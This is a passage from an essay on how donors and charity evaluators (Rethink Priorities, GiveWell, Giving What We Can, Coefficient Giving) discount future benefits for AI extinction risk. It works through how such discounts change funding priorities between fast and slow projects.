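The cut is also the same for benefits that arrive next year and benefits that arrive in 50 years. In one of Rethink Priorities' worked examples, about 90% of the value of the lives GiveWell saves falls in the first five years. Most of a saved child's remaining years would come much later, so the model seems to count the whole value of a life at the moment it is saved. With that timing, a 20% chance that everyone dies in year 10 lowers the value by less than 1%. If each year of life counts when the child lives it, as in project B, the discount is about 17%. Both figures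 are well below 40%. AI is also very unlikely to make a bed net unnecessary in the three years before it wears out.

Biosecurity and nuclear work receive the same 40% cut, because the team thought that AI could make today's efforts there irrelevant too. The team member was less sure about this part, because protective equipment might reduce the risk from AI itself, and biosecurity workers may find it easier to change direction than animal welfare workers. Future versions might use a different discount for both fields to allow for these differences.

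### Why a 90% cut moves little money to AI

The forum user who asked about the 40% doubted that 46% of the fund's money should go to ordinary animal welfare work when AI was advancing so quickly. The team member replied that raising the discount to 90% would barely change the share for animals, give AI safety only a little more, and reduce the total for all catastrophic risks.

This is surprising, because a 90% cut makes other work one-sixth as valuable, relative to AI safety, as a 40% cut does. The reason is how the model divides the money.

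For each fund, the researchers estimate the good that a dollar does in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. They define 14 worldviews, each of which sets how much animals count compared with humans, how much weight each period gets and how far to avoid risky bets. Five of the 14, with 30% of the credence between them, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. The model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money because its best opportunities are funded first. At launch, the model did this with nine methods of settling disagreements between worldviews and averaged the results.

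Cutting the value of all work outside AI safety by the same proportion can't change how bed nets rank against cage-free campaigns or biosecurity within a single worldview. It affects only how they compare with the AI safety fund. Under some worldviews, a donor would not choose that fund at any discount. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* illustrates this with data from March 2026 and a donor who cares only about humans, including those in the far future. The table adds the effect of a 90% cut.

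| Fund | Score if the donor is neutral about risk | After a 90% cut | Score if the donor distrusts the best outcomes | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | 1.12 × 10³⁰ | below zero | below zero |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | no cut | below zero | no cut |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 2,002 | 19,796 | 1,980 |

The donor who distrusts the best outcomes gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile and almost none to the top 1%. Nearly all the expected value of preventing extinction comes from those top results. In the model, the most likely effect of the work is slightly harmful, so without the top results GiveWell scores higher than extinction prevention even after a 90% cut to its score.

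The risk-neutral donor would give the first dollar to biosecurity, which is estimated to do ten times as much good per dollar as AI safety and is still very slightly ahead after the 90% cut. AI safety would soon receive a share as biosecurity's best opportunities ran out. But this result depends on the tenfold estimate, and a donor who thinks the two are equally good before the discount would choose AI safety at any discount above zero.

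The team member suggested that the total for catastrophic risks falls because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. That can't be the whole explanation, because within one worldview the cut never moves bed nets ahead of biosecurity. The fall must come from the way the model combines worldviews.

The scores for catastrophic risks also depend on the time of perils hypothesis, which the researchers largely assumed, partly because many people in the field believe it. They acknowledged that the risk might instead stay flat or keep returning. For the pandemic project, the difference between a recurring 20% risk and lasting safety was about 2,000-fold, whereas the difference between a 40% and a 90% discount is only sixfold.

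By November 2026, Rethink Priorities no longer applied a single cut. Its *Methodology* gives each fund its own multiplier for the ways AI might change its work, and the model handles extinction separately. A multiplier can be above 1, for instance if AI speeds up the research a fund pays for. There are now six methods of combining worldviews instead of nine. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the estimate of AI's effect on each fund is the same under every worldview.

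Separating extinction from AI's other effects makes it easier to avoid double-counting risk, but the new model still needs an estimate of what share of total extinction risk comes from each of AI, biological and nuclear dangers. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in these shares can redirect significant portions of the money.

### GiveWell's 4% a year

GiveWell discounts future gains in income by 4% a year. In an internal document by GiveWell (2020), the rate has three parts:

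- 1.7 percentage points because people will probably be richer later, so the same proportional gain will matter less to them.
- 1.4 points for "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that some unforeseen event or longer-term change prevents the benefits.
- 0.9 points for benefits that don't show up as income, such as better nutrition and less stress, and that probably compound over time.

James Snowden, the researcher who recommended the rate, chose the 1.4 points by judgement to cover catastrophes, political instability and major structural changes in the economy. GiveWell accounts separately for the chance that a recipient dies early. A colleague, Caitlin McGugan, preferred a total rate of 6% but considered 4% reasonable.

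The 1.4 points in GiveWell's 4% discount rate are almost as large as the 1.5% hazard rate used by the donor with the school programme. Over 15 years, the 1.4 points reduce the value of a pupil's extra earnings by about 19%, and the donor's rate reduces it by 20%. But the 1.4 points have to cover everything that could go wrong, while the donor's rate covers only extinction caused by AI. A donor who added 1.5 points to GiveWell's 4% would double-count any AI risk already included in the 1.4 points.

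The 4% applies to income, which for GiveWell's health charities mostly means the higher adult earnings of people who were healthier as children. In 2020 GiveWell did not discount the benefit of preventing deaths. This appears to have changed by 2023, when Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* reported that GiveWell discounted health benefits by the temporal uncertainty component alone. The rate for income was still 4%.

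#### Should AI timelines raise the rate?

In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that 1.4 points must be too low if transformative AI was coming, because the component is meant to cover major changes such as AI transforming the economy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had studied AI timelines in depth, gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that implies 3.8% a year. The median date in the 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers was 2059, which implies 1.9% a year.

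The writer suggested a total discount rate of 7% on Cotra's timeline and 5% on the survey's, including an allowance for other upheavals. A 5% rate would reduce the estimated value of deworming charities by 19%, and a 7% rate by about 45%. Deworming is especially sensitive because most of its estimated value comes from earnings decades later.

A commenter objected to discounting by the arrival of transformative AI, which could take years to affect the poorest countries and might even make a life saved today more valuable by helping the person live longer or better. For life-saving work, the commenter would discount only by the chance of extinction or a global catastrophe. The writer accepted these points, which greatly reduce the adjustment. If transformative AI has a 3.8% chance of arriving each year, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, the hazard rate is about 0.8% a year. Adding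 that to a 4% discount rate gives 4.8%, so the loss for deworming would be somewhat less than 19%.

Shorter timelines would increase the adjustment. The 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, which implies a chance of AGI of more than 9% a year. With the same 20% chance of extinction, the hazard rate would be about 1.9% a year. Still, GiveWell has said that even a total discount rate of 10% would probably not change its list of top charities, though it would lower the estimates of future earnings. Those charities also prevent deaths soon after they spend the money, and a higher discount on earnings does not reduce that benefit.

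#### What reviewers thought of the rate

For a 2023 review commissioned by GiveWell, Rethink Priorities spoke to 15 experts and stakeholders. It recommended raising GiveWell's discount rate only slightly, to 4.3%, because it expected incomes to grow faster than GiveWell had assumed. It kept the 1.4 points for temporal uncertainty. Other organisations linked to effective altruism used figures for existential risk between 0.1% and 2.3% a year, a range that includes GiveWell's number but is wide enough to include almost any other.

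The reviewers found a bigger problem, which is that GiveWell used two different values of η, the number from the Ramsey equation. It used 1.59 to calculate the wealth part of its discount rate but 1 to value the gains themselves. GiveWell values gains in proportion to income, so the wealth part is (η − 1)g, where g is the growth of income. Using 1 in both places would remove that part and reduce the recommended rate from 4.3% to 2.3%. This reduction is larger than the increase from adding a hazard rate of 0.8% or even 1.9% for AI.

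The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three assessments of the review in January 2026. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators generally approved of how the review covered the economics and philosophy of discounting. They agreed that GiveWell should not value wellbeing less merely because it comes later, but disagreed about η and how to discount health.

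One of their criticisms is that GiveWell's 4% rate applies to proportional gains, which makes it hard to compare with other organisations' rates. If incomes grow by 3% a year, it is equivalent to a rate of more than 7% on gains measured in dollars. An extra $100 is a smaller share of income each year, so its value falls by a factor of 1.03 as well as 1.04, or about 1.07 in total. A donor who compared GiveWell's 4% with another organisation's 5% on dollar gains could wrongly conclude that GiveWell discounts future gains less.

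### Giving What We Can's 3.5%

Giving What We Can, by contrast, discounts its members' future donations. A researcher there told Phib that it used 3.5% a year as a best guess and 5% as a conservative estimate, based on the Green Book, the British government's guide to evaluating public spending. The organisation wanted a figure that was useful and easy to justify, even if a more academic approach might have produced a better one.

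The 3.5% is about 19 times the 0.18% a year implied by Ord's one in six. Existential risk was only one of several factors the researcher considered, so the gap doesn't mean that Giving What We Can expects a much higher risk of extinction. The researcher thought the most important factor was how the cost-effectiveness of charities will change. If charities find better ways to use money, later donations could be worth more, which might offset even a high extinction risk.

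Phib still felt that a discount rate didn't capture how much a one in six chance of catastrophe should matter, but the small yearly figure is correct for Ord's estimate. The table compares these practices with the middle profile, which has a 20% chance that everyone dies in year 10.

| Discount | What it covers | Lost after 1 year | After 15 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' 40% at launch | Extinction and other effects of AI | 40% | 40% | 40% |
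| GiveWell's full 4% a year | Wealth, uncertainty and compounding benefits | 4% | 44% | 79% |
| GiveWell's 1.4 points alone | Catastrophe, instability and economic change | 1% | 19% | 43% |
| Giving What We Can's 3.5% a year | All reasons to value later donations less | 3% | 40% | 75% |
| Ord's one in six per century | Existential risk | 0.2% | 3% | 7% |
| Middle profile | Extinction from AI | 0 | 20% | 20% |

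For benefits due in 15 years, Rethink Priorities' and Giving What We Can's discounts happen to be the same size. For benefits due next year, only the flat discount is still that large, even though there is little time for extinction to happen before they arrive.

### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion

A funder can also respond to AI by changing how fast it spends. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. To outsiders, this might look like a decision to help people while there is still time.

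Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives different reasons. The main one is that the foundation expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from its main funder, Good Ventures, and from others. The cheapest ways to save lives will then be harder to find, so it makes sense to fund more of them now. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use larger sums. The foundation accepts that the expected money may never arrive, since much of it depends on the prices of very volatile assets.

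Coefficient Giving calls AI a "secondary factor" in its decision to spend faster on global health. It expects that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that there is less need for global health donations. That is a reason to spend faster only in futures that go well. Another reason is that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster. Coefficient Giving doesn't list extinction among its reasons.

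Extinction risk would also favour spending sooner, so the decision is compatible with a high estimate of that risk, but it isn't evidence for one. A donor who made the same decision because of AI risk wouldn't be following the foundation's reasoning. Coefficient Giving also called the increase a one-off surge, not a new normal level of giving.

The expected money had a larger effect than most extinction discounts would. It led Coefficient Giving to halve the amount of good that a dollar must do to qualify for its global health funding, so a grant can now cost $100 for each year of healthy life it saves. This 50% reduction is larger than the extinction discount for saving a young child, which is 46% even under the high profile.

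GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it expected the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving is also looking for global health work suited to a world changed by AI. In a June 2026 call for proposals, Mousa, a programme officer, noted that global health philanthropy has usually assumed the future will resemble the past. The call covers research, policy and practical projects that respond to how AI might change which health problems people can solve. This approach is more informative than a flat discount, because AI could make some health projects pointless and others much more effective.

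### Do interest rates show that investors expect extinction?

Investors would have a reason to discount for extinction even if they gave nothing to charity. If most of them expect the danger, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by about the annual risk of extinction, as Trammell argued about the returns on savings.

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. AI that goes well would also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now (the ηg term in the Ramsey equation). Low long-term real interest rates would therefore suggest that markets expect neither extinction nor rapid growth from AI.

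To test the link, they used surveys of expected inflation in many countries to estimate real interest rates, and found that long-term rates were higher when people expected faster growth. That supports the part of the argument about growth. It is less direct evidence about extinction, since people who expect to die could save very differently from people who expect to get rich.

The middle profile's 20% risk, spread over 30 years, is equivalent to about 0.7% a year, so it should add about 0.7 percentage points to the real interest rate on a 30-year bond. The high profile should add about 2.3 points, and the low profile only about 0.03, which is too little to detect among ordinary market movements. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against a high risk, but donors can't use them to determine whether a low risk is real.

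Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% a year in 2025, up from below zero at the start of 2022. That rise is about as large as the high profile would predict. But similar bonds yielded around 4% in 2000, when few investors were thinking about AI, and the recent rise has other possible causes. Central banks raised interest rates sharply after 2021 to fight inflation, and governments were borrowing heavily. Investment in data centres can also push rates up, even if every investor expects humanity to survive.

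Other effects of AI could lower interest rates. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, and so may people who think that owning capital will soon be the only way to earn an income. Interest rates could therefore be moderate even if people fear extinction.

Investors also have little to gain from correcting a market that ignores the danger. An investor who expects extinction can bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays off only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings. The investor could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few banks will lend a large sum for 30 years to someone who plans to have nothing left at the end.

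## Does the discount change what to fund first?

The donor with the school programme can now estimate how much of the programme's value the risk from AI removes. Whether the donor should still fund it depends on what else the money could do. A programme that loses 20% of its value falls below an alternative only if the two were already close in value.

### How far ahead a slow project has to be

A project's survival factor, s, is the share of its value that remains after the extinction discount. A slow project still beats a fast one that loses nothing if the slow project was worth more than 1/s times as much before the discount. For a 20% discount, s is 0.8, so the slow project must have been worth more than 1.25 times as much.

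If both projects lose value, the slow project must have been better by a factor of at least the share of value the fast one keeps divided by the share the slow one keeps. Under the middle profile, saving a young child keeps 83% of its value and developing a new crop keeps 80%, so the crop is still the better choice if it was more than about 4% better before the discount. Even if the chance of extinction in year 10 were 90%, the crop would need to be only two and a half times as good.

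Most donors are much less sure than that about how their options compare. Suppose a donor knows only that the slow project is somewhere between a tenth as good and ten times as good as a fast one, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. A 20% discount then reverses the ranking in about 5% of cases, and a 50% discount in about 15%. A 90% discount reverses it in every case where the slow project was ahead.

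A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt*, a forum post about research on AI strategy, applied the same arithmetic to the risk that AI will soon do the research better than people can. A 50% chance of this halves the value of working on a topic now. But the best option in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best in another, so the commenter thought the discount should influence the choice without ruling anything out.

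### Stunning shrimp or studying wild animals

Some animal advocates now prefer projects that help quickly, because they expect AI to transform the world soon. Equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter helps as soon as a processing plant uses it. Research on the welfare of wild animals may take 15 years or more before anyone can act on the results, but it could eventually do much more good because wild animals are so numerous.

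The research also depends on conditions that have little to do with extinction. Donors have to keep paying for it, governments have to stay stable and care about the environment, and people have to keep their influence over natural habitats. Suppose there are five such conditions, each with a 98% chance of holding through any given year. Each has a 74% chance of lasting 15 years, and if they are independent, all five together have a 22% chance. To be the better choice, the research would then have to do about 4.5 times as much good as stunning if all five conditions held. A 20% chance of extinction raises that to 5.7 times.

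If the research would do eight times as much good per dollar as stunning when everything went to plan, its expected value under the middle profile would still be 1.4 times that of stunning. Under the high profile it would be about 0.9 times that of stunning, so stunning would be the better option.

Nobody knows whether the true multiple is eight, because estimates of both projects are very uncertain. Stunning may have been nearly as good as the slower options even before accounting for AI. If the research had only a small lead, the ordinary uncertainties of the next 15 years were already enough to put stunning first.

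One animal advocate guessed in 2026 that AI makes fast projects three or four times more attractive relative to slower ones, and concluded that some projects lasting ten years or more should still be better choices than fast ones. A 20% risk of extinction explains only a factor of 1.25, so AI's other effects would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.4 to 3.2.

A large funder may also want to support some work that takes a long time to produce results, in case the world changes slowly. If wild animal research lost all its funding, the researchers would leave and the field would be hard to rebuild. A small grant could prevent that, but the funder should check that the estimate of the research's value doesn't already include the benefit of preserving the field.

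#### When the effects are too hard to predict

Some people who study AI would give slow projects much less weight. They advise animal charities to count almost none of the benefits that would come after AI has transformed the world, unless there is a specific reason to expect those benefits to last. For example, McDonald's might promise to buy only cage-free eggs, but after that the company may not exist, or nobody may farm hens. In one estimate of a Polish charity's work, companies' pledges were assumed to stay relevant for a median of 37 years, which a rough allowance for AI reduced to nine.

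This advice would hold even if humanity were certain to survive. A 20% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of a late benefit by a fifth, whereas unpredictability can reduce it to zero if a project is as likely to do harm as good. For example, training AI systems to care about the welfare of farm animals might lead them to preserve some form of farming that would otherwise have died out.

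Zero seems too low a value for the egg pledge's late benefits. McDonald's could replace all its staff with machines and still buy cage-free eggs, or AI might change the world no more than the internet did. If such futures have a 30% chance and the pledge becomes irrelevant in the others, the late benefits keep 30% of their value. A campaign for pledges could then beat a fast project if it was more than 3.3 times as good before the discount. Zero is more reasonable for plans to shape the values of distant AI systems, because it is unclear whether they would help or harm.

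### Undercut or outweighed?

A grantmaker who takes AI seriously can fund different projects within a cause or leave the cause altogether. Conrad (2026), who funds alternatives to meat, recommends at least changing projects in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*. Conrad sees at least a 50% chance that AGI or similarly transformative AI will arrive within one to six years and thinks funders outside AI are barely preparing for it. Conrad compares this to the 2024 US election, when Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning but most global health and climate funders failed to plan for the cuts that followed.

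A commenter on *Non-AI Grantmakers* found it strange for grantmakers to accept such short timelines without reconsidering whether to work on AI instead. Conrad agreed that more people should think about it, but expected most to stay because they know their own field and AI funders could hire people with more relevant experience. A further reply was that these grantmakers could help with AI in some other job, and that promoting other causes might draw money away from AI safety.

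A 20% extinction discount has little bearing on this dispute. Suppose a dollar spent on AI safety does ten times as much good as a dollar spent on a school programme. Taking 20% off the school programme's value raises the ratio to 12.5, but AI safety was already the better choice. If AI safety does half as much good, the discount raises the ratio to about 0.6, and the school programme is still the better choice. The discount changes the choice only if AI safety does between 80% and 100% as much good per dollar as the school programme does before the discount.

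Clatterbuck, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, and colleagues argued that AI doesn't make work on other causes useless. In 2025, a critic raised a similar objection, replying that they had missed the main argument for AI work, which is that AI matters far more than anything else. If AI work is more important than nearly every other project, it hardly matters whether AI also makes those projects less valuable.

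Clatterbuck accepted that it wouldn't matter whether AI risk undercuts other work if AI work were always more valuable, but doubted that it is. Some large projects on factory farming or climate change could have huge effects in areas where AI makes little difference. AI can also make a project more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does limited good while very few people know how to make such weapons. If AI gives many people that knowledge, the restrictions become much more important.

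Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that AI reduces the value of other work by 50% to 90%. Clatterbuck rejected that as a general rule too, because AI could make some problems worse and so raise the value of working on them.

The critic is right about donors who can give to anything and are confident that AI work does far more good. But that confidence has to come from evidence about what AI safety work achieves, and a high probability of extinction doesn't provide it. Many people also can't choose freely between causes. The staff of a foundation's animal programme have to spend their budget on animals, so the discount can affect whether they fund shrimp stunning or research on wild animals, even if AI work would do more good than either.

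### Does a higher risk make AI work more valuable?

The value of AI safety work depends on how far it can change the odds of extinction. That may be very little if extinction is almost certain, so a higher risk does not necessarily strengthen the case for trying to prevent it.

Suppose that humanity survives if AI safety research is good enough by the time it is needed, but nobody knows how good it will be. A small improvement matters only if the research would otherwise fall just short. That is unlikely if the risk is 99%, because the research will probably fall far short, or if the risk is 1%, because it will probably be good enough anyway.

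If uncertainty about the quality of the research follows a logistic distribution, which is a kind of bell curve, the same improvement always divides the odds of extinction by the same number. (The odds are the chance of extinction divided by the chance of survival.) Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% lowers the odds from 1/4 to 1/9, a factor of 2.25. At a risk of 99%, the same improvement lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to 44 to 1, which is still a risk of 97.8%. Work that would cut a 20% risk by ten percentage points would therefore cut a 99% risk by little more than one.

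The table covers a smaller improvement that would cut a 20% risk to 19%. The last column shows the ratio of this improvement's value to that of a slow project whose benefits all come after the danger, scaled to equal 1 at a 20% risk.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Percentage points removed by the same work | Value of the work relative to a slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
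| 50% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.07 | 5.2 |

As the risk rises, AI work becomes more valuable relative to slow projects at every step in the table. Up to a risk of about 50%, AI work gains value while slow projects lose it. Above that, both lose value, but slow projects lose it faster. Cash transfers that help before the danger arrives keep their full value, so the middle column also shows the value of AI work relative to them. That value is about a fifteenth as large at a 99% risk as at 20%. A donor who is almost certain of extinction therefore has a strong reason to give up on slow projects, but less reason than a moderately worried donor to choose AI safety over helping people now.

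This model won't suit every kind of AI work. Someone might put the risk at 99% because no technical method seems likely to succeed, and still think a campaign for an international ban on superintelligence could achieve much more than the table suggests.

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* raises the question of whether any project would deserve funding at a risk of 90% to 99% but not at 1% to 10%. A commenter who works on prioritization answered that reliable figures would be extremely useful for dividing budgets among causes and for judging whether a project does good or harm. The table supports the point about budgets. The value of AI work relative to a slow project is about 50 times as high at a 50% risk as at 1%. Precision matters much less between 90% and 99%.

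#### If the danger is close

People who expect extinction often expect it soon, which could make each contribution to AI safety count for more. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that if AGI arrives soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on its safety, so each of them can expect to contribute more.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, people could learn more and gather money and staff. If the effective altruism movement's resources keep growing by 10% to 25% a year, they will be two to six times as large after eight years.

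The date of the AI transition could also affect how good the future is if humanity keeps control of AI. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor each roughly estimated that this future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if the transition came in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. At the upper figure, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case. They rated 2045 worse than 2035, mostly because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence by then.

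MacAskill and Taylor warn that they could easily have reached a different ranking had they made the estimates on another day. They conclude that experienced researchers who can start immediately may have the most influence if AI comes early, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well when there is no time to train people or start organisations. A rich donor who expects extinction within a year or two therefore can't assume that a large gift to AI safety would do much, and may have a better case for cash transfers than for AI safety or slow projects.

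### Work that makes the future better

Some long-term work aims to improve the future that humanity will have if it survives, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that this work is of roughly the same priority as preventing extinction. The expected value of the future is approximately

S × F

where S is the chance of avoiding extinction and any other catastrophe that would leave the future almost worthless. F is the expected value of the future if we avoid them, as a share of the best future that humanity could realistically achieve.

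MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival (S) and a future that, if we survive, is 10% as good as it could be (F). The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

Because S and F multiply, work on quality loses value in proportion to any fall in the chance of survival. If a project raises F from 10% to 11%, it adds 0.8 points to the expected value when S is 80%, 0.5 points when S is 50%, and 0.01 points when S is 1%. With F at 10%, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1 points whatever the value of S. An extra point of quality is therefore worth more than an extra point of survival whenever S is greater than F. If F is 10%, this holds until the risk of extinction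 reaches 90%.

The 20% risk in MacAskill's example was an illustration. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill gave a slightly lower personal estimate, which covered all nearly worthless futures, including those in which people survive. For someone who puts the risk at 60%, completely solving the problem of quality would be worth six times as much as solving the problem of survival, compared with 36 times at 20%.

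These ratios compare the sizes of the two problems and leave out how hard each is to solve. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* guesses that a given effort makes 10 to 100 times less progress on quality than on survival, but that quality is also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these differences roughly cancel. It says the most neglected work may take years to produce results and looks better if AGI is at least three years away. A short timeline can therefore lower the value of this work even if humanity is certain to survive.

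Preventing extinction may also be worth less than the average value of F suggests, because the worlds that need saving may be worse run than most, like the violent worlds in Trammell's example of nuclear war. In one of Forethought's examples, this effect reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe to about a fifth of what the averages imply. A donor who thinks AI safety outweighs everything else should check whether it still does after a correction of this size.

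Reducing extinction risk can also conflict with improving the future's quality. Forethought describes a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% worse. If the future without this government would be worth 100 units if humanity survives, the expected value is 95 units with the government and 99 without it. A 20% chance that AI kills everyone, with or without the government, lowers these values to 76 and about 79, so not creating the government is still better. A risk that reduces the value of every option by the same proportion doesn't change their order.

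### Donors who avoid long shots or spread their money

The threshold rule assumes that a donor always chooses the highest expected value. Many donors also want a good chance of making a difference, and will turn down an option that is unlikely to succeed even if its expected value is higher. Suppose stunning shrimp is certain to do 1 unit of good, while research on wild animals has a 10% chance of doing 20. The research has an expected value of 2 units, or 1.6 after a 20% extinction discount. With or without the discount, a donor who maximises expected value would fund the research, and a very cautious donor would refuse because it has at least a 90% chance of failing.

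The same caution can keep donors away from AI safety. One donation has only a tiny chance of preventing extinction, so a donor who dislikes long shots may not switch to AI safety, however large the discount on other work. This is one reason raising the Cross-Cause Fund's flat cut from 40% to 90% moved so little money to AI safety.

A donor's caution can make the discount matter more. A donor who insists on at least a 20% chance of success would accept the wild animal research if its five conditions have a 22% chance of holding. A 20% risk of extinction lowers that chance to 18%, so the donor would reject the research.

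When a donor divides money among several projects, the discount usually has a gradual effect. The commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* assumed logarithmic returns, so the good done by the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If x is the amount spent on a project and s is its survival factor, the next dollar is worth s/x times the project's importance. The best division makes this value equal across projects, so equally important projects should receive money in proportion to s.

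Suppose a donor would split $1 million equally between a fast project and a slow one if there were no risk. A 20% discount on the slow project reduces its share from $500,000 to about $444,000. A 50% discount reduces it to about $333,000, and at 90% the project still gets about $91,000. A donor who gave everything to the best project would instead give the slow project nothing as soon as it fell behind.

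Many foundations set separate budgets for separate causes, partly because they don't know how to compare, for example, helping people with helping animals. The discount then affects only how they divide the money within each budget, so its effect depends heavily on which projects share a budget. Clatterbuck pointed out that if a funder groups AI with other threats to humanity and keeps the total fixed, every extra dollar for AI safety must come from work on the other threats. Pandemic prevention could then lose money because of AI even as AI makes engineered viruses more dangerous, while the budget for bed nets stays the same.
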